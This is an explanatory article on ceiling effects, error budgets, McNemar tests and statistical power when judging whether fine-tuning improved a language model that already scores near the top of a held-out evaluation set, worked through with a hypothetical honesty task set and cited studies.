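# Ceiling effects when evaluating fine-tuned models: what a held-out set can show when the baseline already passes

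## Baselines, held-out sets and ceiling effects

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a fairly small set of chosen examples to change how it behaves, for example to make it more honest or less inclined to flatter. To find out whether the training worked, researchers usually run a behavioural evaluation, in which they count the model's acceptable answers to a set of prompts before and after fine-tuning. A ceiling effect occurs when scores are already so close to the top of the scale that the evaluation can show little improvement. If the model answers nearly every prompt acceptably before fine-tuning, the second count can hardly exceed the first, whether or not the training worked.

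### From a behaviour to two scores

An evaluation of this kind starts with a behaviour narrow enough to grade, such as admitting that it did not open a file, rather than a broad trait like honesty. The researchers then write tasks, each made up of one prompt or scenario and a rule for passing. The grader that applies the rule may be a person, a simple program or another language model with written instructions.

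Next, the researchers put some tasks into the training data or use them as patterns for it. They keep the others out of training and use them for evaluation, as the held-out set. Without this division, a high score after tuning might mean only that the model had memorised the answers.

The researchers grade the model on the held-out set, fine-tune it, and grade it again on the same tasks with the same rules. "Baseline" means the model before this fine-tuning, or its score, and "tuned model" means the model afterward. The baseline model has already been through pre-training, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, and often through other rounds of fine-tuning. The pass rate is the share of graded answers that pass, on one task or over the whole set. The evaluation's result is the difference between the baseline's pass rate and the tuned model's.

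In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief). The agents tried these methods on small open models, training for about 30 minutes per attempt. For each misbehaviour, they saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not on one further benchmark, which was kept under a separate user account that only the evaluating program could read. The top-ranked method beat the baseline on the hidden benchmark for all ten misbehaviours.

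Held-out tasks can be close to the training data or far from it. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes HonestyBench, a collection of factual questions with 560,000 training samples. About 38,000 evaluation questions come from the same five datasets as the training questions, and another 33,000 come from five different datasets. Improvement on the first group shows that what the model learned carries over to new questions of a similar kind, while improvement on the second is evidence of a broader change. Both kinds of held-out set can still contain easy tasks, which a model passes because it already behaved well on them before fine-tuning.

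Suppose a team wants to make a model more honest about its own work. In one of the tasks they write, a user asks whether all the software checks ran, and the log shows that two did not. The model passes if it says so. The team holds out 100 tasks and samples one answer to each. The baseline passes 95.

If a baseline model passes 95 of 100 held-out honesty tasks, its headroom, the distance between its score and the highest possible score, is 5 percentage points. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines headroom the same way on a scale from 0 to 1, as 1 minus the baseline's accuracy. Only the five failed tasks, the error budget, can improve. If tuning makes the model perfectly honest, it passes five more tasks. Any honesty it gains in situations the 100 tasks don't cover has no effect on the score.

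### The ceiling effect in psychology and health research

Ceiling effects are a well-known problem in fields that test people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, give the usual definition, "score limitation at the top of a scale", and warn that the effect can seriously distort estimates in most kinds of data analysis. One example is the Mini-Mental State Examination, a dementia screening test with a maximum score of 30. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* points out that healthy adults may all score near 30, so the test has little power to tell them apart without a wider range of questions.

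Ceiling effects are worst when the same people take a test twice. *The Childbirth Experience Questionnaire (CEQ)*, a Danish validation study of a survey for new mothers, explains that someone who gets the top score the first time cannot score higher the next time. The same limit applies to a model evaluated before and after fine-tuning.

Health researchers often use the rule of thumb that a scale has a ceiling effect if more than 15 percent of respondents get the highest possible score. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients with spinal fractures in Japan, applied this rule to the patients' baseline scores. The 15 percent threshold does not carry over to pass/fail tasks, because every answer gets either the lowest or the highest possible score. Even a set with a 50 percent pass rate would exceed the threshold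 at both ends of the scale.

A refinement of the rule carries over much better. The Anti-Clot Treatment Scale measures how satisfied patients are with blood-thinning treatment. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* reports that 10.3 percent of respondents had the maximum total of 75 points, which is within the limit. It also reports that 43.1 percent were too close to the maximum for the scale to detect a reliable improvement in any one of them. Many of these patients had not reached the maximum, but the questionnaire would still not show it if they became more satisfied. Similarly, the honesty set with 95 passes leaves some room above the baseline, but that room may be less than the smallest improvement anyone could prove.

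Whether a test has a ceiling depends on who takes it. A dementia screen works on the patients it was designed for, even if healthy adults get nearly full marks. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), an evaluation of how safely AI agents act inside companies, dropped GPT 6.1 Sol and GPT 6 Astra and added two models of the Seed family because the models in its original plan scored near the ceiling. Changing the models suits a comparison across models, but it is less useful to a team that wants to tune one particular model and has to find tasks on which that model still fails.

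### The floor effect, and why direction matters

In a floor effect, the opposite of a ceiling effect, scores are so close to the bottom of the scale that they have little room to fall. This matters here because safety researchers often count misbehaviour instead of good behaviour. If 1 percent of answers show misbehaviour, that rate can fall by at most one percentage point, and the pass rate for the same answers, 99 percent, can rise by at most one.

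Low baseline rates are common. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) reports how often untuned models showed various unwanted or odd behaviours, measured from four answers to each prompt. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had an average score below 0.06 on every behaviour except one. It scored exactly zero on two behaviours, so no fine-tuning could have produced a measurable reduction in those.

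When a model rarely gives misaligned answers before fine-tuning, a test has little room to show improvement but can still show a large decline. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) demonstrates this with training examples that were well behaved in their original setting but taught models habits that were wrong elsewhere. In the tests on gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from between 0.6 and 3.4 percent before fine-tuning to between 29.2 and 51.1 percent after it. On privacy, it rose from 0.2–2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent. Similarly, an honesty set with a baseline of 95 out of 100 can reveal a large drop in honesty after tuning, even though it is poorly suited to detecting a gain.

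Chen and colleagues included a benchmark only if the baseline scored above 0.05 and below 0.9, on scales where higher is better. The upper limit excludes benchmarks with too little room for improvement. The lower limit excludes benchmarks on which the model almost never succeeds, because it may lack the ability to do the task, and training it to behave well would not supply that ability. A misbehaviour rate of 1 percent corresponds to a score of about 0.99, so the upper limit would exclude a benchmark with that baseline, as it would the honesty set.

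### Benchmark saturation and training plateaus

People in AI more often talk about benchmark saturation, which overlaps with the ceiling effect but concerns comparisons between models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which many developers report scores. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the top-performing models. The leading scores must be so close that chance could explain the differences, and they must approach the highest level that any model has reached on the benchmark. If the leading scores are close together but don't approach that level, the researchers call it stagnation.

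To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard and subtract the fifth, $s_5$, from the first, $s_1$. They divide the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in such a gap, and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the standard error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, a gap of 1 point. The standard error is 3.4 points, and the index is 0.92.

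Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study labels high or very high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. These counts depend heavily on how the index is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so MATH-500 counts as if it had about 22. By our own arithmetic, using all 500 would lower its index to about 0.14, in the "low" band, although the gap between the models would still be too small to separate them by the usual standard. When the study tried other settings, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but only 18 to 48 percent of the benchmarks kept their label. It therefore seems much safer to use these data to compare how saturated benchmarks are than to conclude that nearly half are saturated.

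The index also has no term for how close scores are to the top of the scale. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, gets 0.99 even though its leading models score around 79 percent, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. A team that tuned one of those models would still have about 20 points of headroom. Conversely, a private set of 100 honesty tasks has no leaderboard, so it can't be saturated in this sense, but its one baseline may still score 95.

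When the study considered all factors jointly, age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, though part of the link with size is built in, since more questions shrink the standard error in the formula. The trend with age alone was modest: 42.9 percent of benchmarks from the previous two years were saturated, against 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. Secret test questions made no visible difference, but the evidence is thin because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had them. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be good news, since on a valid benchmark it may mean that models have mastered the task.

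In a training plateau, unlike a ceiling effect, further training stops improving the model, whatever its score. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) contains a clear example from work on matching image models with text models, which is what "align" means in the title. The researchers scored each pair by how often it ranked the right caption first for an image. One pair scored 0.216 after 100 passes through the training data and 0.215 after 300. The maximum score is 1, so the test had ample room to register an improvement. A flat score near the maximum would not show a plateau, because the model may have kept improving in ways the test cannot register. (The paper uses "ceiling" for a different quantity, which predicts the level to which a pair of models will converge.)

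### What a p-value is

Suppose the honesty score rises from 95 to 98. The increase may be due to the training or to chance. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. A different hundred tasks of the same kind would also have given a slightly different score.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from "no change" as the observed one if the training made no difference. For example, a fair coin tossed 10 times gives a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, about 11 percent of the time, so the p-value for 8 heads is about 0.11. For 9 heads it is about 0.02 (our own arithmetic).

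Researchers often use a 5 percent significance level, calling a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Nine heads would meet this threshold, but eight would not. When the training has no effect, up to one comparison in twenty will still come out significant, which is a false alarm.

P-values are commonly misread in two ways. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the coin has a 2 percent chance of being fair, since the calculation assumes that it is fair. And a p-value above 0.05 does not show that there is no effect, because eight heads are quite compatible with a loaded coin. Similarly, the age trend of Akhtar and colleagues is not significant when taken alone, which leaves open whether benchmarks saturate as they age.

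The 0.05 threshold for statistical significance is also a convention. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, which concerns the automatic rewording of prompts, tested whether tasks with more headroom improved more. The p-value was 0.053, so the result was "not statistically significant", but almost the same data could have given 0.049 and the opposite label. The correlation was 0.047, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. That is tiny under either label, and it is more informative than the p-value.

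Small sets of tasks make it easy to mistake luck for a finding. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of claims about models that improve by training on their own output, describes a test that used only ten prompts to measure how often a model refuses requests. The refusal rate fell by 10 points during training, which fitted earlier reports that such training erodes safety. With one answer per prompt, a 10-point fall is a single changed answer. The fall did not replicate with 50 prompts.

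## The largest gain a held-out set can show

The baseline failed five of the 100 honesty tasks, so tuning can improve the verdict on at most five. The usual exact test for before-and-after verdicts requires at least six improved tasks to reach significance at the 5 percent level. Even a tuned model that passes all 100 tasks would therefore not show a statistically significant improvement.

The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

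1. A task can go from fail to pass only if the baseline failed it, so the error budget caps the number of gains.
2. When a test compares two models task by task, an improvement needs some minimum number of gains to count as significant.
3. If the baseline failed fewer tasks than that minimum, no tuned model can produce a significant improvement on the set.

The cap on gains comes from simple counting, so it holds for any training method. The minimum needed for statistical significance is more open to dispute because it depends on the choice of test, the significance level and the number of tasks that get worse.

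### Gains, losses and discordant pairs

Grading both models on the same tasks gives each task a pair of verdicts. If tuning works perfectly on the honesty set, the counts are:

| | Tuned model passes | Tuned model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline passes** | 95 | 0 |
| **Baseline fails** | 5 | 0 |

Five tasks go from fail to pass (gains), and none go from pass to fail (losses). Gains and losses together are the discordant pairs, the tasks on which the two models get different verdicts. The change in the pass rate is the number of gains minus the number of losses, divided by the number of tasks.

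Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, used the same table to study what models forget in the training stages after pre-training. They counted individual questions because gains cancel losses in an average, and knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They also calculated a ceiling on improvement, but set it at the share of questions that the model truly knows after training. This is a much looser limit than the error budget. For a model that goes from 95 to 100 percent, their ceiling is 100 percent, although only 5 percent of the questions could have improved.

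### The exact McNemar test

The standard test for such a table is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Its exact version uses only the discordant pairs and treats each one as a coin toss.

If the training made no difference, the baseline and the tuned model are in effect the same model answering twice. When one answer passes and the other fails, the pass is equally likely to come from either model. Harmon and colleagues give an extreme case, in which two models guess at random on yes/no questions. On average, a quarter of the questions go from right to wrong, and by the same reasoning another quarter go from wrong to right. Chance alone can produce many gains, but it should produce about as many losses.

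If every discordant pair is a fair coin toss, the p-value for $g$ gains and a smaller number of losses $l$ is

$$p = 2\sum_{x=0}^{l}\binom{g+l}{x}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{g+l}$$

The sum adds up the probabilities of getting $l$ losses or fewer, and the factor of 2 includes equally lopsided results in the other direction. With no losses, only one term remains:

$$p = 2 \times 0.5^{\,g}$$

Four gains give a p-value of 0.125, five give 0.0625 and six give 0.031. It therefore takes at least six gains to get below 0.05, and the perfect tuned model in the honesty example reaches only 0.0625.

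The formula for the p-value does not include the number of tasks. Five gains without a loss give 0.0625 whether the set has 100 tasks or 10,000. If a team adds 900 tasks that both models pass, the p-value does not change, because those tasks contain no information about which model is better. A larger set helps only if the baseline fails some of the new tasks.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that the difference on one particular set of prompts is a fixed quantity, and that a statistical test makes sense only if those prompts are a sample from a larger population. Five extra passes need such a test because a team that tunes for honesty mainly wants to know how the model will behave on other prompts like these 100.

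### How losses raise the requirement

If the tuned model fails even one task that the baseline passed, six gains are no longer enough. By our own arithmetic from the formula above, the requirements are:

| Losses | Fewest gains for significance | p-value | p-value with one gain fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 | 0.057 |

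In this range, each loss requires two more gains to reach significance. One offsets the loss, and the other is needed because a loss is also evidence that verdicts change by chance. The net improvement needed for significance therefore rises from six tasks to nine.

### The smallest sets that allow six gains

A baseline has to fail at least six tasks before six gains are possible. Dividing six by the baseline's failure rate gives the smallest set that meets this condition, and the same division works for the larger error budgets that losses call for (our own arithmetic):

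| Baseline pass rate | Tasks for 6 failures (no losses) | Tasks for 8 failures (one loss) | Tasks for 10 failures (two losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 95% | 120 | 160 | 200 |
| 98% | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| 99% | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |

These are bare minimums. On a set of 120 tasks with a baseline of 95 percent, tuning has to fix all six failures and break nothing for the result to be significant. Fixing five of the six, which most people would consider a great success, is not enough. To have a good chance of detecting a realistic improvement (high power), a design needs considerably more tasks.

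The table also shows why a limit on the baseline's score does not guarantee enough room for improvement. Chen and colleagues accepted only benchmarks with a baseline score below 0.9. On a set of 40 pass/fail tasks, a baseline that passes 35 scores 0.875, which is within that limit but leaves only five tasks on which a fine-tuned model could improve.

The failures should also be distinct, since the coin-toss calculation treats tasks as independent. If six failed tasks are rewordings of a single scenario, a model that learns to handle that scenario gains all six. The formula still gives 0.031, although the evidence is closer to that of a single gain.

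### A study that ran into the limit

Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, describes an experiment that could not have succeeded and admits realizing this too late. The study tested controllers rather than fine-tuning. Controllers are programs that try to improve a language model's answers while the model is in use, for example by sampling several answers and taking a vote. Some of them had a gate, which estimated how reliable the model's first answer was and replaced it if the estimate was too low. Two of these gated controllers asked the model the question again in three different wordings and replaced the first answer if fewer than half of the new answers agreed with it.

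One part of the experiment tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Without a controller, the model got 56 right and four wrong. A gate that leaves correct answers alone can improve only those four. Fixing all four would give a p-value of 0.125, and a significant result takes six fixes, so the experiment, as Sethi writes, "had no positive outcome available to it".

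Three of the six controllers also had a gate for replacing doubtful answers, but none of the gates fired on any of the 60 problems, so the first answers all stayed in place. This problem is separate from the small number of baseline errors. Even on a set with hundreds of errors, a gate that never fires would change nothing, so the flat result would not show whether replacing doubtful answers helps.

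Even so, all three gated controllers scored 95.0 percent, against 93.3 percent for the model alone, a difference of one problem. Each controller had requested its own first answer from the model instead of reusing the stored one, and the model did not always give the same answer twice. Sethi had set the temperature, which controls the randomness in word choice, to zero for these requests, so the model should always have picked the most likely next word. When Sethi repeated identical requests for all 60 problems, the answers disagreed on one problem, which accounted for every gain by all six controllers. One of the voting controllers also lost a problem that the model alone had solved, so its score did not change.

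Such disagreements at temperature zero are common on commercial services. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that attributes them mainly to changes in server load, which alter the number of requests processed together in one batch. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, adds that the remaining variation affects only the few items on which the model is almost evenly split between two options. One such item was enough to produce the entire apparent improvement in Sethi's arithmetic results.

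In a side test, Sethi applied three gates to the 60 stored answers and drew the replacement answers separately. Each gate fired on one or two problems, fixing one answer and harming none. One gain without a loss has a p-value of 1, so this result cannot distinguish a useful gate from luck either.

The other part of the experiment left more room for improvement. In MiniHouse, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the model alone solved 52 of 60 tasks, so six gains were possible. The best controller, which used voting without a gate, had four gains and no losses. Sethi estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws the 60 tasks at random thousands of times and recalculates the improvement each time. The 95 percent interval was 1.7 to 13.3 percentage points, which excludes zero. But the exact test gives a p-value of 0.125 for four gains and no losses. By our calculation, only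 1.6 percent of redraws leave out all four improved tasks, so this kind of interval will exclude zero after any four gains without a loss. The exact test is the more cautious choice when so few tasks change.

Sethi puts the "minimum detectable effect" at 10 percentage points. That is six gains on 60 tasks, the smallest result that can be significant. But by Sethi's own calculation, the test would detect a true 10-point improvement only 56 percent of the time.

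The study is small, with one run per task and a single model in the main experiment. This makes its findings about controllers less certain but hardly affects the error budget, which is arithmetic.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

The cap on gains is the same for a fine-tuned model as for a gate, because neither can improve on a task that the baseline already passed.

An ideal gate leaves correct answers unchanged, so the number of baseline errors limits both gains and discordant pairs. Fine-tuning changes the network that produces every answer, so a tuned model can also fail tasks that the baseline passed. On the 100-task honesty set, a tuned model can gain at most five tasks but lose up to 95. Because losses only raise the number of gains required, the limit is at least as strict for fine-tuning as for Sethi's gates.

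Losses of this kind seem to be common. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (*Self-Preservation in Language Models*, 2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 256 medical exam questions and then tested it on four unrelated sets of questions about science, common sense and arithmetic. On average, 3.56 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61 percent from wrong to right. The average score rose by only 0.05 percentage points, even though about one answer in fourteen had switched between right and wrong.

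In another experiment, Cho and colleagues trained a smaller model at five learning rates, which set how strongly each training step changes the model. The model kept 97 percent of its previously correct answers at the lowest rate and 82 percent at the second-highest. If the honesty model kept 97 percent of its 95 passes, it would lose about three tasks. By our own arithmetic, it would then need twelve gains, but its error budget is five. This comparison is probably too pessimistic, because Cho and colleagues measured side effects on unrelated abilities, whereas honesty training should make honest answers more stable. But even one loss would raise the number of gains needed from six to eight.

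Fine-tuning has no gate that could fail to activate, but a training run too weak to change the model's behaviour would also leave the score unchanged, for reasons unrelated to the held-out set.

### Does the minimum have to be six?

Many statisticians would object to using the exact McNemar test. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions of the test and advised against ever using the exact one because they consider it much too cautious. At the 5 percent level, its false alarm rate averaged only 2.0 percent across 9,595 scenarios. This happens because small counts allow only a few possible p-values. With no losses, for instance, the p-value jumps from 0.0625 to 0.031, with no possible value in between.

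One example from Fagerland and colleagues is a study of 21 children who had stem cell transplants. Seven children developed overreactive airways after the transplant, and one child who had the condition before no longer had it. The exact p-value is 0.070, which is not significant. Fagerland and colleagues prefer the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.039.

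The mid-p test always requires exactly one gain fewer than the exact test (our own arithmetic), so with no losses it requires five. McNemar's original version, which approximates the coin tosses with a bell curve, requires only four. It uses the statistic

$$z = \frac{g-l}{\sqrt{g+l}}$$

and counts a result as significant if $z$ is at least 1.96. Four gains without a loss give exactly 2. For the honesty set and its error budget of five, the choice of test thus decides the outcome:

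| Test | Fewest gains, no losses | p-value for 5 gains, no losses | p-value for 5 gains, 1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, two-sided | 6 | 0.063 | 0.219 |
| Mid-p, two-sided | 5 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| Bell-curve approximation, two-sided | 4 | 0.025 | 0.102 |
| Exact, one-sided | 5 | 0.031 | 0.109 |

The exact test guarantees that its false alarm rate never exceeds the stated level, and the mid-p test does not. But the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5 percent in the 9,595 scenarios, and the bell-curve version's never exceeded 5.4 percent. A team that chose the mid-p test in advance could fairly report a perfect score on the honesty set as significant.

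Changing the test moves the limit by only one or two tasks. The tuned model would still have to fix every failure, and a single loss would make the result non-significant on all four tests. If the baseline failed three tasks or fewer, none of the two-sided tests could give a significant result even for a perfect model, so changing the test helps little when the baseline scores 98 or 99 out of 100.

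The exact test also remains in use. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026), for example, reports exact McNemar p-values for models that answer questions about videos. The two tests can also disagree on large sets. Kotawala found that two models differed by 0.46 percentage points on about 10,000 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by the bell-curve version and 0.054 by the exact test. A team should choose its test before seeing the results, because otherwise it can pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

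The tests so far are two-sided, meaning they count a lopsided result in either direction as evidence against "no change". A team that only wants to know whether the model improved could use a one-sided test, which halves the p-value for a gain. Five gains without a loss then give 0.031. This is legitimate if the team decides on it beforehand and would treat a decline the same way as no change. Treating a decline that way is hard to defend for safety training. If a model became less honest after honesty training, the team would want to know and would probably report it. Testing for gains at 5 percent and also reporting declines at 5 percent allows false alarms up to 10 percent of the time.

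**A different threshold.** Since the 5 percent level is a convention, a team could choose another. With no losses, the exact test requires at least

$$1 + \log_2\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

gains at significance level $\alpha$. This works out, after rounding up, to five gains at 10 percent, six at 5 percent and eight at 1 percent. A looser threshold lets the perfect honesty model through, at the price of twice as many false alarms. No reasonable threshold would help a set on which the baseline fails a single task, because the smallest possible p-value there is 1.

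**A Bayesian estimate.** One could also give up on thresholds and ask how far the result should change one's mind. Take the long-run share of discordant pairs that are gains, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. The probability that gains outnumber losses in the long run then starts at 50 percent. After $g$ gains and no losses, it is

$$1 - 0.5^{\,g+1}$$

Five gains raise the probability that the change is an improvement to 98.4 percent, which is substantial evidence even though the result is not significant under the exact test. (We calculated all the figures in this example ourselves.) The probability depends on the starting assumption, and a sceptic who starts as if they had already seen nine gains and nine losses reaches only 85 percent. Both figures concern only the direction of the change, not whether the improvement is large enough to matter.

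I think this is the best argument against discarding the honesty result. Five gains out of five are evidence, and a team should report them. But the number of tasks the baseline fails also limits a Bayesian estimate. If the baseline fails two tasks, a perfect tuned model can raise the probability from 50 to at most 87.5 percent. If it fails one, the maximum is 75 percent.

The baseline may have failed some of the five tasks by chance and might pass them if asked again, just as Sethi's model changed its answer to one arithmetic problem. The cap still holds for the recorded run, since a tuned model cannot gain more tasks than the baseline failed. But the same baseline might fail three tasks or eight in another run, so an error budget based on one answer per task is only an estimate.

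## How many tasks are needed near the ceiling

At a baseline of 95 percent, a set of 120 tasks contains six baseline failures on average, just enough for a significant result if tuning repairs them all. But the number varies between sets and may be as few as four or as many as nine in a particular set. We calculate a 56 percent chance of six or more, so even a tuned model that never fails would show a significant improvement only slightly more than half the time.

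That 56 percent is the design's power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which still means missing a real effect of that size one time in five. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design can detect with a given power.

### Where the factor of 2.8 comes from

Each task scores +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 if the verdict stays the same. The average of these scores is the change in the pass rate. If the scores have standard deviation $\sigma_D$ and the $n$ tasks are independent, the standard error of the average is $\sigma_D/\sqrt{n}$.

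An observed improvement is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true improvement were exactly that large, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half the time, so the power would be 50 percent. To clear the threshold 80 percent of the time, the true improvement has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the sum:

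$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{2.8\,\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also gives the formula the other way round, for the number of tasks needed to detect a true difference $\delta$:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points when $\sigma_D^2$ is 1/9 takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

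The value of $\sigma_D$ depends on how many verdicts change. If a share $a$ of the tasks are gains and a share $b$ are losses, then

$$\sigma_D^2 = a + b - (a-b)^2$$

We calculate that detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 150 tasks if there are five gains and no losses per hundred tasks, and about 460 if there are ten gains and five losses.

Comparing two models can take thousands of tasks when many verdicts change between them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared models with copies stored at lower numerical precision. In two comparisons on 200 arithmetic problems, 25 and 22 percent of the verdicts changed, but most of the changes cancelled out. Working backwards from the formula gives net differences of about 2 points and 1 point. Neither was significant, and detecting differences of that size would have taken 4,923 and 17,347 problems.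 *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that studies of this kind routinely have too little power and should state their minimum detectable effect in advance.

### Why less noise does not help at the ceiling

The formula seems to give a smaller number of tasks when the baseline is high. Scores near 100 percent vary less by chance than scores near 50 percent, so $\sigma_D$ is smaller and a given improvement is easier to detect. Detecting a 3-point improvement takes about 254 tasks if the fine-tuned model fails no task the baseline passed, roughly a quarter of Miller's 969.

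But the largest possible improvement shrinks faster than the chance variation does. If the tuned model passes everything, the gains are exactly the tasks that the baseline failed, and the standard error of the improvement is the same as that of the baseline's own score. For a baseline with pass rate $p$, Miller gives this as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near the ceiling, cutting the failure rate to a quarter roughly halves the standard error, but it also cuts the headroom to a quarter. On 100 tasks, the figures are (our own arithmetic):

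| Baseline | Standard error (points) | Headroom (points) | Headroom in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 50 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 98% | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The value in the last column must be at least 2.8 for 80 percent power. With 100 tasks, a tuned model that passes every task reaches 2.8 if the baseline passes 90 percent of them, but not if it passes 95 percent.

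### Tasks required for 80 percent power

The exact McNemar test allows a more reliable calculation, because a tuned model that causes no losses needs six gains. If it repairs every failure, the number of gains equals the number of tasks that the baseline fails, which varies by chance from one set of tasks to another. The chance of at least six reaches 80 percent when the expected number is about 7.9. If the model repairs only half the failures, the expected number of failures has to double to about 15.8. We calculated the required sets from the binomial distribution and added the results of the 2.8 formula for comparison:

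| Baseline | All failures repaired, 2.8 formula | All failures repaired, exact test | Half repaired, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71 | 78 | 157 |
| 95% | 150 | 157 | 315 |
| 98% | 385 | 394 | 790 |
| 99% | 778 | 790 | 1,580 |

Sethi also arrived at 157 tasks as the number needed to detect a true improvement of 5 points. With the 60 tasks in Sethi's experiment, the test would have detected an improvement of that size only 7.9 percent of the time. With 100 tasks, the minimum detectable effect is about 7.8 points, more than the 5 points of headroom in the honesty example.

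The mid-p test, which needs one fewer gain, reduces the number of tasks needed from 157 to about 134. Losses increase the number by much more. If tuning repairs every failure but also breaks 1 percent of the tasks that the baseline passed, the exact test needs nearly 300 tasks at a baseline of 95 percent (again our own arithmetic). Repairing only half the failures therefore requires about as many tasks as repairing them all with a few losses.

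These figures are for planning before the team grades the baseline. After grading, the team knows how many tasks the baseline failed and can calculate the power directly. If tuning has a 50 percent chance of fixing each failure and doesn't break any task that passed, 15 failures give 85 percent power and eight give 14 percent.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. On Sethi's 60 tasks, the six gains needed for significance amount to 10 points, so if the true improvement were 5 points, any significant gain would be at least double that. Small sets can also get the direction of a difference wrong. Lin used 900 questions to compare ways of choosing which frames of a long video a model sees. In 35.8 percent of random 200-question subsets, the difference had the opposite sign from the one on the full set. The minimum detectable effect with 200 questions was 8.3 to 10.4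 points, but papers on this subject usually report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions.

### The GLUE benchmarks in 2020

The problem is older than current language models. In 2020, Card, Henderson and colleagues, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that researchers then used to claim progress. They estimated the minimum detectable effect of each test against the best model of the time and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record:

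| Test | Questions | Best score | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 | 1.31 |

On WNLI, which tests whether a model understands what a pronoun refers to, a new model would have had to close almost all of the 5.5-point gap to a perfect score to have an 80 percent chance of its improvement being detected. SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones, is much larger, but a new model would still have had to remove more than a third of the remaining errors to have the same chance. Card and colleagues suggested enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2. QNLI had the highest score of the four but was still usable because it had three times as many questions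 as SST-2.

Card and colleagues also estimated that only 46 percent of the past comparisons had adequate power. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, so this estimate relies on a statistical model of how often the competing systems agreed. They recommend calculating power by simulation. The evaluator chooses a true improvement and an agreement rate, generates thousands of artificial sets of verdicts, runs the planned test on each and counts how often the result is significant. This method also works when there is no convenient formula, such as when the tuned model has a few losses.

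### Paired and unpaired comparisons

The calculations so far assume that both models answer the same tasks. In an unpaired design, each model gets its own tasks, or the researchers have only the two total scores. The standard error of the difference is then

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

A paired comparison usually has a smaller standard error because some tasks are hard for both models, and subtracting one model's verdicts from the other's cancels out that shared difficulty. Miller calls this a "free" reduction and recommends pairing whenever it is feasible.

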